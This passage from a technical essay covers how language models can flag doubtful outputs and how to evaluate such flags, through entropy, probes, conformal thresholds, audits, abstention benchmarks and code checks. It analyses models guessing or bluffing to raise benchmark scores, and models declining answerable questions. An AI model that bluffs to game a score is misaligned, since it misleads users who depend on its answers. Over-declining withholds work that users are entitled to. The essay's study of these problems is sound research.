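with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Here *x* is the number from the Chernoff bound. If *x* is 2.11, for example, a guess that is at least 50 percent likely to be wrong gets a reliability of 0. A 40 percent chance gives 0.27, and anything below about 18 percent gives 1. With plain erasures, the same *x* would put a single cutoff at 32 percent.

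### Letting the checker choose the threshold

A model that sends only flags has to set the threshold before the checker knows how much doubtful material there is. If it sends a score for each output, the checker can set the threshold. Given the same scores, an accounts department could check even slightly doubtful amounts before making a payment, while another department making a rough estimate could check nothing.

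The experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much the threshold can matter. Two versions of their system used the same scores to decide whether to keep a claim or make it vaguer. One used fixed thresholds, and the other set its thresholds using separate examples with known labels. The version with fixed thresholds made about 2,100 claims vaguer and let through about 70 unsupported ones. The other made about 260 claims vaguer, which kept much more detail, but let through about 150 unsupported ones.

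Goren and colleagues' method lets the user specify an acceptable error rate, then uses labelled examples to find a matching threshold. In their tests, the error rate on new answers was usually close to the target. The method depends on the new questions resembling the labelled ones.

A checker can also try several thresholds, as Forney's decoder does, if it can recognise a good result. A programming system could rewrite the least certain function, run the tests, and rewrite the next function if they fail. A reviewer without such a test can start with the most doubtful items and stop when the expected harm from an error no longer justifies a check.

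All of this requires scores that rank wrong outputs below right ones. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to give each claim its own confidence, so that a user can set the threshold afterwards. On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, a randomly chosen correct claim had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent before training and 50 percent for guessing. On biographies, training raised the share of correct claims from 46 to 66 percent, but the confidence scores separated right claims from wrong ones slightly less well, at 68 percent instead of 69.

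## How to get a model to say when it is unsure

Every flagging rule needs a measure of doubt. A radio receiver gets one from the signal, because a voltage close to the boundary between two symbols is doubtful. A language model writes an invented date as fluently as a real one, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide. There are five main alternatives:

| Source of the flag | What it shows | Access needed | Extra cost |
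|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How evenly the model spreads probability over its options | Probabilities | Almost none |
| Repeated answers | Whether the model gives the same answer again | Outputs only | Several more answers |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | Outputs only | A few words or a second query |
| Probe | Internal patterns that accompany mistakes | The model's internals | Labelled examples, then almost none |
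| An "I don't know" option | Whether the model chooses it | Outputs only | None, or a second query |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, it might give one option 97 percent and the other three 1 percent each, or it might give the four options 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. *Entropy* expresses the difference as a single number:

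entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over the options. The entropy is 0.17 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options.

These probabilities are often well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues explain that pretraining rewards a model for giving real text a high probability. If the model gave a group of outputs more probability than its share of the text, shifting some of it elsewhere would improve the score, so training tends to remove the mismatch. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after the reinforcement learning that followed, and users normally get the later version.

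In free text, an answer's probability is also split among its different wordings. "Paris" and "It was Paris" can each have a low probability even if the model gives nearly all of its probability to answers that name Paris.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, tried token entropy on four small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four tests and got about 40 percent of them wrong. Flagging the answers with unusually high entropy caught only a fifth of the mistakes. Extra training on the task made two of the models more confident, and the method hardly helped with them after that.

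### Agreement among repeated answers

The software that runs a language model usually picks tokens with some randomness, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. Disagreement among the answers is a sign that the model is unsure. This method works with any model, but asking five times takes about five times as much computation.

Suppose the five answers to a question about someone's birthplace are "Paris", "in Paris", "Paris, France", "the French capital" and "Lyon". As pieces of text they all differ, and their entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. *Semantic entropy* first groups the answers that mean the same thing. Four fifths of the answers now fall in one group and one fifth in another, so the entropy is

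−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50

Five matching answers would give 0, and a split of three to two would give 0.67.

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on 130 prompts, including school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as listing three colours in a fixed format. They sampled five answers to each prompt from four models and took the most common as the final answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50 percent.

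| Model | Wrong answer ranked as more doubtful |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 64% |

The figure for GPT-4o is uncertain (range 51 to 77 percent) because the model made few mistakes. Across the models, the method worked best on the formatting instructions (96 percent) and much less well on the multiple-choice questions (66 percent) and mathematics questions (68 percent).

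Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, can make a large difference when the answers are free text, like the one about Paris. Arana and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy offers no measurable benefit over comparing the extracted answers, but their questions had a number, a letter or a pass-or-fail result as the answer. They note that the two methods are practically equivalent in that case.

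Repeated sampling misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. If it gave each of these answers half the time, five samples would all agree in one case out of 16, with an entropy of zero. Repeated sampling would easily have caught the three different dates it gave for Adam Kalai's birthday.

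### Stated confidence

A builder can also ask the model for a percentage, or show it its own answer and ask whether it is correct. How well the second approach works depends heavily on the model. In *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested it on factual questions, which they chose separately for each model so that the model lacked the necessary information for about a quarter of them. According to their scores, Llama 3 8B rejected about 52 of every 100 answers, 15 right and 37 wrong. Llama 2 7B rejected only about 4 of every 100, although half of all its answers were wrong.

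In the experiment with four small models, self-checking reduced the number of wrong answers from 40 to 33 per 100. The published figures imply that it never rejected a right answer, which is unlikely, so it is unclear how many right answers the method rejects.

Training can make stated confidence more informative, as it did in Liu and Wang's experiment with FactBench.

### Probes and answers abandoned midway

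A model processes text by computing internal numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict from them whether the model's answer will be right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A probe may therefore detect a warning sign that is missing from the written answer.

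Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use a probe to stop a model partway through an answer. After every token, the probe estimates how likely the attempt is to end in a right answer, and the system stops once the estimate falls below a threshold. Stopping early is useful because step-by-step reasoning can be long, and wrong attempts tend to be longer than right ones. Judging the question alone could save all of this work but reveals little about where the reasoning might fail, while judging the finished answer saves none of it.

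The system stops an attempt when its estimated chance of success falls below the value of the fallback. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and passing the problem to a person 0.3, the system stops an attempt with an estimated 25 percent chance of success. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, this rule never does worse on average than letting every attempt finish.

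The rule can still stop too early. Suppose the next few lines will change the 25 percent chance to either 50 percent or zero, with equal probability. Stopping now is worth 0.3, but waiting and then stopping only if the chance has dropped to zero is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. A single later check can therefore score higher than the rule when doubtful attempts sometimes recover.

To train the probe, Davidov and colleagues ran a model on problems with known answers and labelled every position in an attempt according to whether the attempt ended correctly. The probe adds only about 10,000 parameters to a model with several billion. They tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a threshold that abandoned 90 percent of attempts:

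| Model | Right if every attempt finishes | Right among the 10% kept | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 91% | 75% |

Such a strict threshold also discards many good attempts. Out of 100 problems, Qwen2.5 would have solved 43, but it answered only 10 and got about 9 right. About 34 of the 90 abandoned attempts would therefore have succeeded. The method saved 92 to 95 percent as many tokens as judging the question alone did. When only one attempt in ten was abandoned, it saved 63 to 86 percent as many.

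### Offering "I don't know"

The easiest method is to add "I don't know" to the list of possible answers. In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, the small models rarely chose it, and wrong answers fell only from 40 to 38 per 100.

Their own method, Second Guess, asks each question twice, first with the four normal options and then with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. If the model's choice changes in any way, the system flags the answer. The following results per 100 questions were calculated from the published averages:

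| Method | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers released | Distance load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Token entropy | 8 | 5 | 32 | 77 |
| Second Guess | 20 | 9 | 20 | 70 |

Second Guess caught half of the mistakes, and about 68 percent of its flags were on wrong answers. If an unflagged mistake adds twice as much to a checker's load as a flag does, flagging reduces the load when more than half of the flags are on wrong answers. Here the reduction is only about an eighth.

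Most of these flags came from answers that switched to another ordinary option. On one test, Qwen changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to something else. The extra option therefore mainly exposes unstable answers by disturbing the model's choice.

The method helps less as models improve because stronger models make fewer mistakes for it to find. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal added the number of wrong answers released to the number of right answers withheld, then fitted a line relating the reduction in this total to model accuracy. The predicted benefit reaches zero at an accuracy of about 83 percent. They tested the models without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026.

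### Setting a threshold on held-out examples

An entropy of 0.50 doesn't show how often answers with that score are wrong. A builder can measure this on *held-out* examples, which are questions with known answers that weren't used to develop the score.

Suppose the builder wants an error rate of at most 5 percent among accepted answers. A threshold accepts 200 of the held-out answers, and 4 of those, or 2 percent, are wrong. This could be luck, but if the true rate were 5 percent, there would be a 2.6 percent chance of seeing 4 errors or fewer, so the builder can be more than 95 percent confident that the threshold meets the target. With 5 errors, that chance would be 6.2 percent, too high for the same confidence.

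Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that accepts the most answers makes it more likely that the chosen threshold looks good only by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accounts for this by dividing the permitted probability of a false conclusion among the thresholds it tries.

*Conformal prediction* instead guarantees that the set of answers it returns will contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach for tasks with a fixed list of answers. Each answer gets a score for how unusual it looks, such as 1 minus its probability, and the set includes every answer that scores at or below a threshold.

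To find the threshold, a builder could score the right answer to each of 99 held-out questions and take the 90th smallest score. If the next question comes from the same source, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so it has a 90 percent chance of falling at or below the threshold.

If a system accepts sets with one answer and flags sets with several, the 90 percent guarantee does not limit the error rate among accepted answers, because it applies to all questions together. Suppose 40 of 100 sets contain a single answer, and 8 of those answers are wrong. If only 2 of the other 60 sets miss the right answer, the guarantee still holds, even though 20 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. To limit errors among accepted answers, the builder has to test those answers directly, as in the example with 200.

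Nobody can list all possible answers to an open question, so Noorani and colleagues sample answers from the model and add an item called "everything else" for cases where none of the samples is right. An answer set that contains this item in effect flags the question. Some flags are unavoidable if the sets must cover the right answer for 90 percent of questions and the model finds it for only 60 or 70 percent.

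The system uses an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimator, to estimate how likely it is that the right answer is still missing. The method estimates the chance that the next sample will be a new answer by dividing the number of answers that have appeared exactly once by the number of samples. If five samples are A, A, A, B and C, only B and C have appeared once, so the estimate is 40 percent. The system keeps sampling as long as another answer is likely to reduce this chance enough.

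All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the held-out ones. Suppose accepted answers are wrong 2 percent of the time on routine questions and 15 percent of the time on unusual ones. If 80 percent of the accepted answers are to routine questions, the overall error rate is 4.6 percent, which meets a 5 percent target. If that share falls to 50 percent, the error rate rises to 8.5 percent with the same model and threshold. Builders can catch such changes only by continuing to check some accepted answers.

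### Why test scores reward guessing

Developers can train a model to abstain, instead of adding a flag from outside. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining.

Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it has seen them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimator suggests that a similar share of birthdays is missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that has only been pretrained should then get roughly 20 percent or more of such facts wrong.

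These mistakes need not reach the user. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did simple arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make up an answer. Later training could move a language model in that direction, but developers compare their models on tests that give no credit for saying "I don't know".

Guessing can only raise a model's score on such tests, which is how o4-mini scored slightly above GPT-5-mini on accuracy despite making far more errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including GPQA for science, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. Some of the tests also use a language model as the grader, which may mark a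 bluff as correct.

Kalai and colleagues therefore think that separate tests for invented facts will have little effect while the main tests reward guessing. They want the main tests to adopt their proposed penalties. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because the tests still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

### How often current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones to get a net score. A right answer therefore counts as +1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, which suits a checker for whom a wrong answer does twice as much harm as an abstention, compared with a right answer.

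The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong and never abstains, its hallucination rate is 100 percent, even though only 10 percent of its answers are wrong.

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. The approximate results per 100 questions follow from these figures. The last two columns give the cost of the wrong and missing answers to a checker, measured in flags:

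| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Cost at a ratio of 2 | Cost at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5 | 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 82 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 54 | 230 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for any checker who considers an error more than about 1.5 times as bad as a flag. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent.

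A model that gets more questions right doesn't necessarily guess less. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2 percent right, compared with 65.4 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5. But the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. The newer model therefore gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was the same. For a checker with a ratio above 2, the newer model was worse.

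Even so, the leading models have improved greatly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored just above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By September 2026, the best score on the original version was 44, according to Artificial Analysis. Google's models changed the most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. The questions have changed since then, but probably not enough to explain a fall to 11 percent or less.

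### Is scoring the main obstacle?

This fall is evidence against a strong version of Kalai and colleagues' argument, because a developer sharply reduced wrong answers while most tests still counted only right ones. But the fall came after a prominent test had begun to penalise wrong answers, so it also fits the view that developers respond to scores.

Some scoring has changed too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on the factual test a weight of 10 percent in the company's overall index, and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. For a model with 60 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 35 abstentions, a guess raises the index only if it has at least a 60 percent chance of being right, whereas any guess could help if only accuracy counted.

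Better scoring also can't help a model that is unable to identify which of its answers are doubtful. The four leading models that received explicit penalties on SimpleQA still answered too often. Kalai and colleagues expect the scoring to work mainly by changing how developers train their models, so this result doesn't refute them. But it suggests that developers have to improve models' ability to identify doubtful answers as well as the incentives.

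Tests that reward abstention also have a weakness. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the factual test, at 1 percent. A model can get a rate that low by declining almost every question it can't answer, or by declining almost every question, including ones it can answer. The rate is therefore informative only together with the number of right answers.

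### Rewarding abstention in training

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. In one common version, the model attempts the same question several times, and training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times. It is right once, wrong five times, and abstains twice by answering "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. Wrong answers and abstentions are both 0.125 below average, so training discourages them equally. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, the average is −0.5. An abstention is then 0.5 above average and a wrong answer 0.5 below it, so the model learns to abstain more.

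The same rewards discourage abstention on easy questions. If the model is right six times, wrong once and abstains once, the average reward is 0.625, and abstaining earns less than that. The rewards therefore encourage the model to learn which questions it is likely to get right.

This works only if the model sometimes abstains. If all eight attempts are wrong, they all receive the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. Developers may first have to show the model examples of questions it should decline.

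Training can also reward accurate confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper cited by Kalai and colleagues, trains models to reason about their uncertainty. One suitable reward subtracts a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it always states 100 percent, the average penalty is 0.30. Stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty.

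Kalai and colleagues propose checking a model's behaviour instead of the confidence percentages it outputs. The tester repeats the same questions with several confidence targets and counts the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each. A model is *behaviourally calibrated* if it answers exactly when its chance of being right is above the target.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

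Ordinary reasoning training can make models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions that a model should not answer outright. These questions had no known answer, left out necessary information, rested on a false premise, asked for a subjective judgement or depended on outdated facts. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training for reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24 percent on average, and the decline occurred even in mathematics and science, which such training covers directly.

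A likely reason is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with a definite answer and rewards the model for finding it. Such training does little to teach the model that some problems have no solution. This would also explain how a reasoning model can recognise internally that a problem is unsolvable and still produce an answer.

The results apply to models from 2025, and AA-Omniscience shows how much abstention can change in a year. But its questions have answers, while AbstentionBench includes some that nobody could answer as asked, so a model that has learned to decline questions about obscure facts may still accept a false premise.

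### When a model flags too much

Telling a model to abstain when unsure can make it decline questions that it could have answered. Kim, Kim and colleagues measured this on a test where the necessary information was available for three quarters of the items, either in the model's memory or in a passage supplied with the question. The table shows approximate results for Llama 3 8B per 100 items:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable |
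|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50 | 49 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure | 38 | 14 | 29 | 19 |
| Contrastive decoding with abstention | 52 | 18 | 15 | 15 |

(The counts were calculated from the published scores. The paper's printed formula for coverage also includes abstentions on answerable questions, but the scores fit together only without them.)

The instruction removed 35 wrong answers and 12 right ones. Many checkers would find this worthwhile, but 29 of the 48 abstentions were on answerable questions.

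Kim and colleagues' remedy, *contrastive decoding with abstention*, needs no extra training. The system runs the model with three prompts: one contains only the question, one adds the passage, and one also includes an instruction to abstain. At each token, it combines the three sets of predictions. It gives more weight to the first or second prompt if that prompt makes the model more certain than a blank question and passage would. If neither does, the prompt with the instruction to abstain gets most of the weight.

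This roughly halved the number of answerable questions that the model declined, and right answers rose to 52, partly because the model made better use of the passages. A similar method without an option to abstain got 62 items right and 38 wrong. Compared with that method, adding abstention removed 20 wrong answers and lost 10 right ones, and it left the checker about 30 items to resolve. If one error counts as much as two flags, the total burden falls from the equivalent of about 75 flags to 65. If an error is no worse than a flag, the version that never abstains is better.

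## How to test whether flags point at errors

Whether flags help depends on where they land, and a builder can measure that with three numbers. The error rate *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong. The hit rate *h* is the share of wrong outputs that carry a flag, and the false-flag rate *f* is the share of correct outputs that carry one. With standard decoding, each output adds to the distance load as follows:

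| Output | Share of all outputs | Added to the load |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no flag | *p*(1 − *h*) | 2 |
| Wrong, flagged | *ph* | 1 |
| Correct, flagged | (1 − *p*)*f* | 1 |
| Correct, no flag | (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives the average load per output:

load = 2*p* − *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without flags, the load is 2*p*. Flags reduce it only if *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, that is, if more than half of the flagged outputs are wrong (a flag precision above one half).

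If flags are independent of errors, wrong and correct outputs are equally likely to get one, so *h* equals *f* and the load becomes 2*p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*). As long as fewer than half of the outputs are wrong, adding such flags raises the average load.

### Four sets of flags for one code

Suppose an outer code has 255 symbols and a minimum distance of 33, and each symbol it receives independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The last column of the table gives the probability that the load reaches 33, where repair is no longer guaranteed.

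| Flags | Average number of flags | Flag precision | Average load | Load reaches 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 25.5 | 14% |
| *h* = 80%, *f* = 2% | 15.0 | 68% | 20.1 | 0.9% |
| *h* = 80%, *f* = 5% | 22.3 | 46% | 27.4 | 17% |
| Placed at random | 22.3 | 5% | 45.6 | 96% |

The second and third rows have the same hit rate, but one set of flags nearly eliminates failures and the other makes them slightly more common. Correct symbols outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small change in the false-flag rate has a large effect. The break-even false-flag rate is 4.2 percent. Placing the same number of flags at random raises the average load to 45.6, far beyond the 32 the code can always repair.

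By the same calculation, a checker with price ratio *λ* should find checking flagged outputs worthwhile when the flags' precision exceeds 1/*λ*. If a missed error costs as much as 40 checks, a precision of 2.5 percent is enough. When 5 percent of the outputs are wrong, even random flags pass that test, because checking any output is worthwhile on average, and checking all of them would save even more. A fairer test for this checker is whether the flags find more errors than the same number of random checks, which they do if their precision is higher than the overall error rate.

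### Auditing both groups

To measure these rates, someone has to find out which outputs are wrong, including some that have no flag. Checking only the flagged outputs reveals flag precision but not how many errors the flags missed. One way to run such an audit is as follows:

1. Choose the flagging threshold on one set of examples and then leave it alone.
2. Draw separate random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs from new work.
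3. Shuffle the two samples together and hide the flags from the people who judge the outputs, so that a flag can't influence the verdict.
4. Calculate the error rate in each sample and scale it up to the whole group.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and flags 590 of them. Auditors check 100 flagged outputs and find 68 wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval for flag precision runs from about 58 to 77 percent, entirely above 50 percent. If precision is closer to 50 percent, it takes more checks to show that it is above 50 percent. For example, if 55 percent of the sampled flags are on errors, it takes about 400 checks to get an interval that barely excludes 50 percent.

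Errors are rarer among the unflagged outputs, so the sample of unflagged outputs has to be larger. If the auditors check 100 of them and find one error, the 9,410 unflagged outputs could contain from 2 to more than 500 errors. If they check 1,000 and find 11, the range narrows to about 50 to 185. The best estimate is then about 104 missed errors and 401 flagged ones, which gives a hit rate of 79 percent. Given the uncertainty in both samples, the hit rate could be from about 65 to 90 percent.

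If an audit of 300 unflagged outputs finds no errors, the builder can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate among unflagged outputs is below 1 percent.

The sample of flagged outputs is enough to decide whether flags reduce the average load, because that depends only on the flags' precision. To find out whether the remaining errors are few enough for the checker to handle, we need the sample of unflagged outputs.

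*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for AI agents that work with human reviewers, which separates choosing a threshold from testing it. The procedure uses development cases to find the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target, then freezes that policy and tests it statistically on held-out cases. If people review only finished work, a builder can try many policies on saved results. But if a person can step in midway and change what the agent does next, each policy needs a new run or a simulation.

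Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 clinical audits, such as checking a patient's record for acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level. By itself, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To qualify at a reliability of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference in workload.

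### Plotting risk against coverage

A single audit tests one threshold. To compare thresholds, a builder can plot selective risk against coverage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual way to make this plot, which is to sort the outputs from least to most doubtful, release them one at a time, and record the error rate among those released so far.

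The ten questions from the first example of selective prediction, of which the model got seven right, give these points:

| Answers released | Risk with the model's ranking | Risk with a perfect ranking | Average risk with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 7 | 14% | 0% | 30% |
| 8 | 25% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A flat curve means the scores are unrelated to errors, so withholding doubtful answers doesn't make the rest more reliable. Averaged over all ten levels of coverage, the risk is 12.8 percent with the model's ranking and 6.5 percent with a perfect one. The difference of 6.3 percentage points measures how far the model's ranking falls short of the best possible.

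An average over the whole curve includes thresholds that nobody would use, so the same paper also tunes the threshold to target error rates and measures how far the error rate on test examples is from each target. For a builder who wants at most 5 percent of released answers to be wrong, the part of the curve near a 5 percent error rate matters most.

The curve also shows when a system achieves a low error rate by flagging nearly everything. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a model to decline programming tasks that it would probably fail. One used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own text. The other ran several of the model's programs and checked whether they behaved alike. Both kept the risk within the same limit, but the first had to decline more than 80 percent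 of the tasks and the second about 30 percent.

### Why a good ranking can produce bad flags

Research on detecting errors often reports the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-flag rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output is scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one, which is the ranking measure used in the earlier comparisons of uncertainty scores. Assigning scores at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

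AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but flag precision does. If a system flags 80 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of correct ones, precision is 94 percent when half of the outputs are wrong, 46 percent when 5 percent are wrong, and 14 percent when 1 percent are wrong.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained probes to find the exact token at which an invented passage begins. In the test data for one model, 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4 percent) began such a passage. Their simplest classifier had an AUROC of 0.90, but it found only 39 percent of these tokens, and only 32 percent of its flags were correct.

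These rates imply about 103 correct flags and 220 false ones. If every missed starting point counted as an error, the flags would raise the total load from 530 to about 647. Another classifier, which took the surrounding tokens into account, had almost the same AUROC but flagged far fewer tokens. It found 23 percent of the starting points with a precision of 54 percent, and its flags would lower the load from 530 to about 521. The task is unusually strict because it counts a flag on the second word of an invented passage as false, even though such a flag could still help someone checking the text.

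*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the area under a curve of precision against hit rate (recall), which is more informative when errors are sparse. But this area can be high just because most outputs are wrong. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested nine detectors on AI answers about medical images. One of them, RadFlag, had an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.55 on five models. On the model where it did worst, its precision-recall area was 73 percent. Random flags would have scored about 76.5 percent, because that share of the model's answers contained invented content.

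A high AUROC can also come from a flaw in the test. If people or another model wrote a benchmark's wrong answers, those answers may differ in style from the correct ones, and a detector can learn the style. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks every AUROC above 0.85 in three ways. It resamples the test set 1,000 times to see how stable the score is, shuffles the labels, which should bring the score down to about 0.5, and compares the detector with a baseline that sees only the text. On two benchmarks, this baseline beat a detector that used the model's internal activations, so the detector's high score was poor evidence that it had found an internal sign of error.

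### The evidence from computer code

Programming is a good field for checking whether flags match errors, because tests can show whether a program works. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) takes two measures of uncertainty designed for ordinary language and applies them to programs. One is semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning. The other measures how strongly a model's later answers depend on its earlier ones.

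Sharma and David had the models write five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style tasks, and compared the measured uncertainty with the share of tests that the top program passed. A useful uncertainty measure should have a clearly negative correlation with that share. On the easy problems, GPT-3.5's correlations were −0.04 and −0.02, and none of the unadapted measures had a statistically significant correlation in any of the experiments.

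Their explanation is that the methods compare programs in the wrong way. A model can judge whether two sentences in ordinary language mean roughly the same thing, but two programs are equivalent only if they behave identically on every input. Programs that look completely different can do the same thing, while programs that differ in one character, such as < instead of <=, can give different results.

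Sharma and David repaired the measures by grouping programs according to behaviour. They used *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with symbols in place of particular inputs and works out what it would do along each possible path. Two programs went into the same group if the software found no difference between them within ten seconds. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between the repaired entropy measure and correctness was about −0.5 on easy, medium and hard problems. For an older model, CodeGen, it was weaker, at −0.24 to −0.31.

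A correlation of −0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in test results, so many mistakes still go unnoticed. The entropy formula is also unusual because it adds up −ln *p* for the groups without weighting each term by *p*. For five equally weighted programs, it gives 1.83 for a four-to-one split and 1.43 for a three-to-two split, whereas ordinary entropy is higher for the more even split. The correlation may therefore reflect the number of different behaviours more than how evenly the programs divide among them.

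Sharma and David also used the repaired scores to decide which programs to accept, and this worked much better than using the model's own probabilities. They report that only 0.01 percent of decisions wrongly accepted a program. That can't be right, since one mistake among all 831 problems in the benchmark would be 0.12 percent. The other figures fit better if 0.01 is a proportion, or about 1 percent.

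In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL and found how the language methods fail. The component that compares meanings put nearly all the programs for a problem into one group, whether or not they did the same thing. The entropy was therefore close to zero for both right and wrong programs and could not be used to flag the wrong ones.

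For four of the five models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 on Python, barely better than guessing. When Bouchard and colleagues instead asked a language model whether two programs would produce the same outputs, the AUROC rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 for all five. The improvement was smaller on Java, where the best grouping methods reached only about 0.70. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's boilerplate makes repeatedly generated programs more alike, which leaves less disagreement to measure.

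Running the programs gives a more direct comparison than asking a model about them. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ran ten programs per task on 1,000 generated inputs. If each input has only one right output, two programs that disagree can't both be right, so the probability of disagreement is at most twice the probability that a program gives a wrong output. Across 16 models, disagreement revealed about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made mistakes. With GPT-4o, increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50 raised this share from just over 70 to just over 80 percent.

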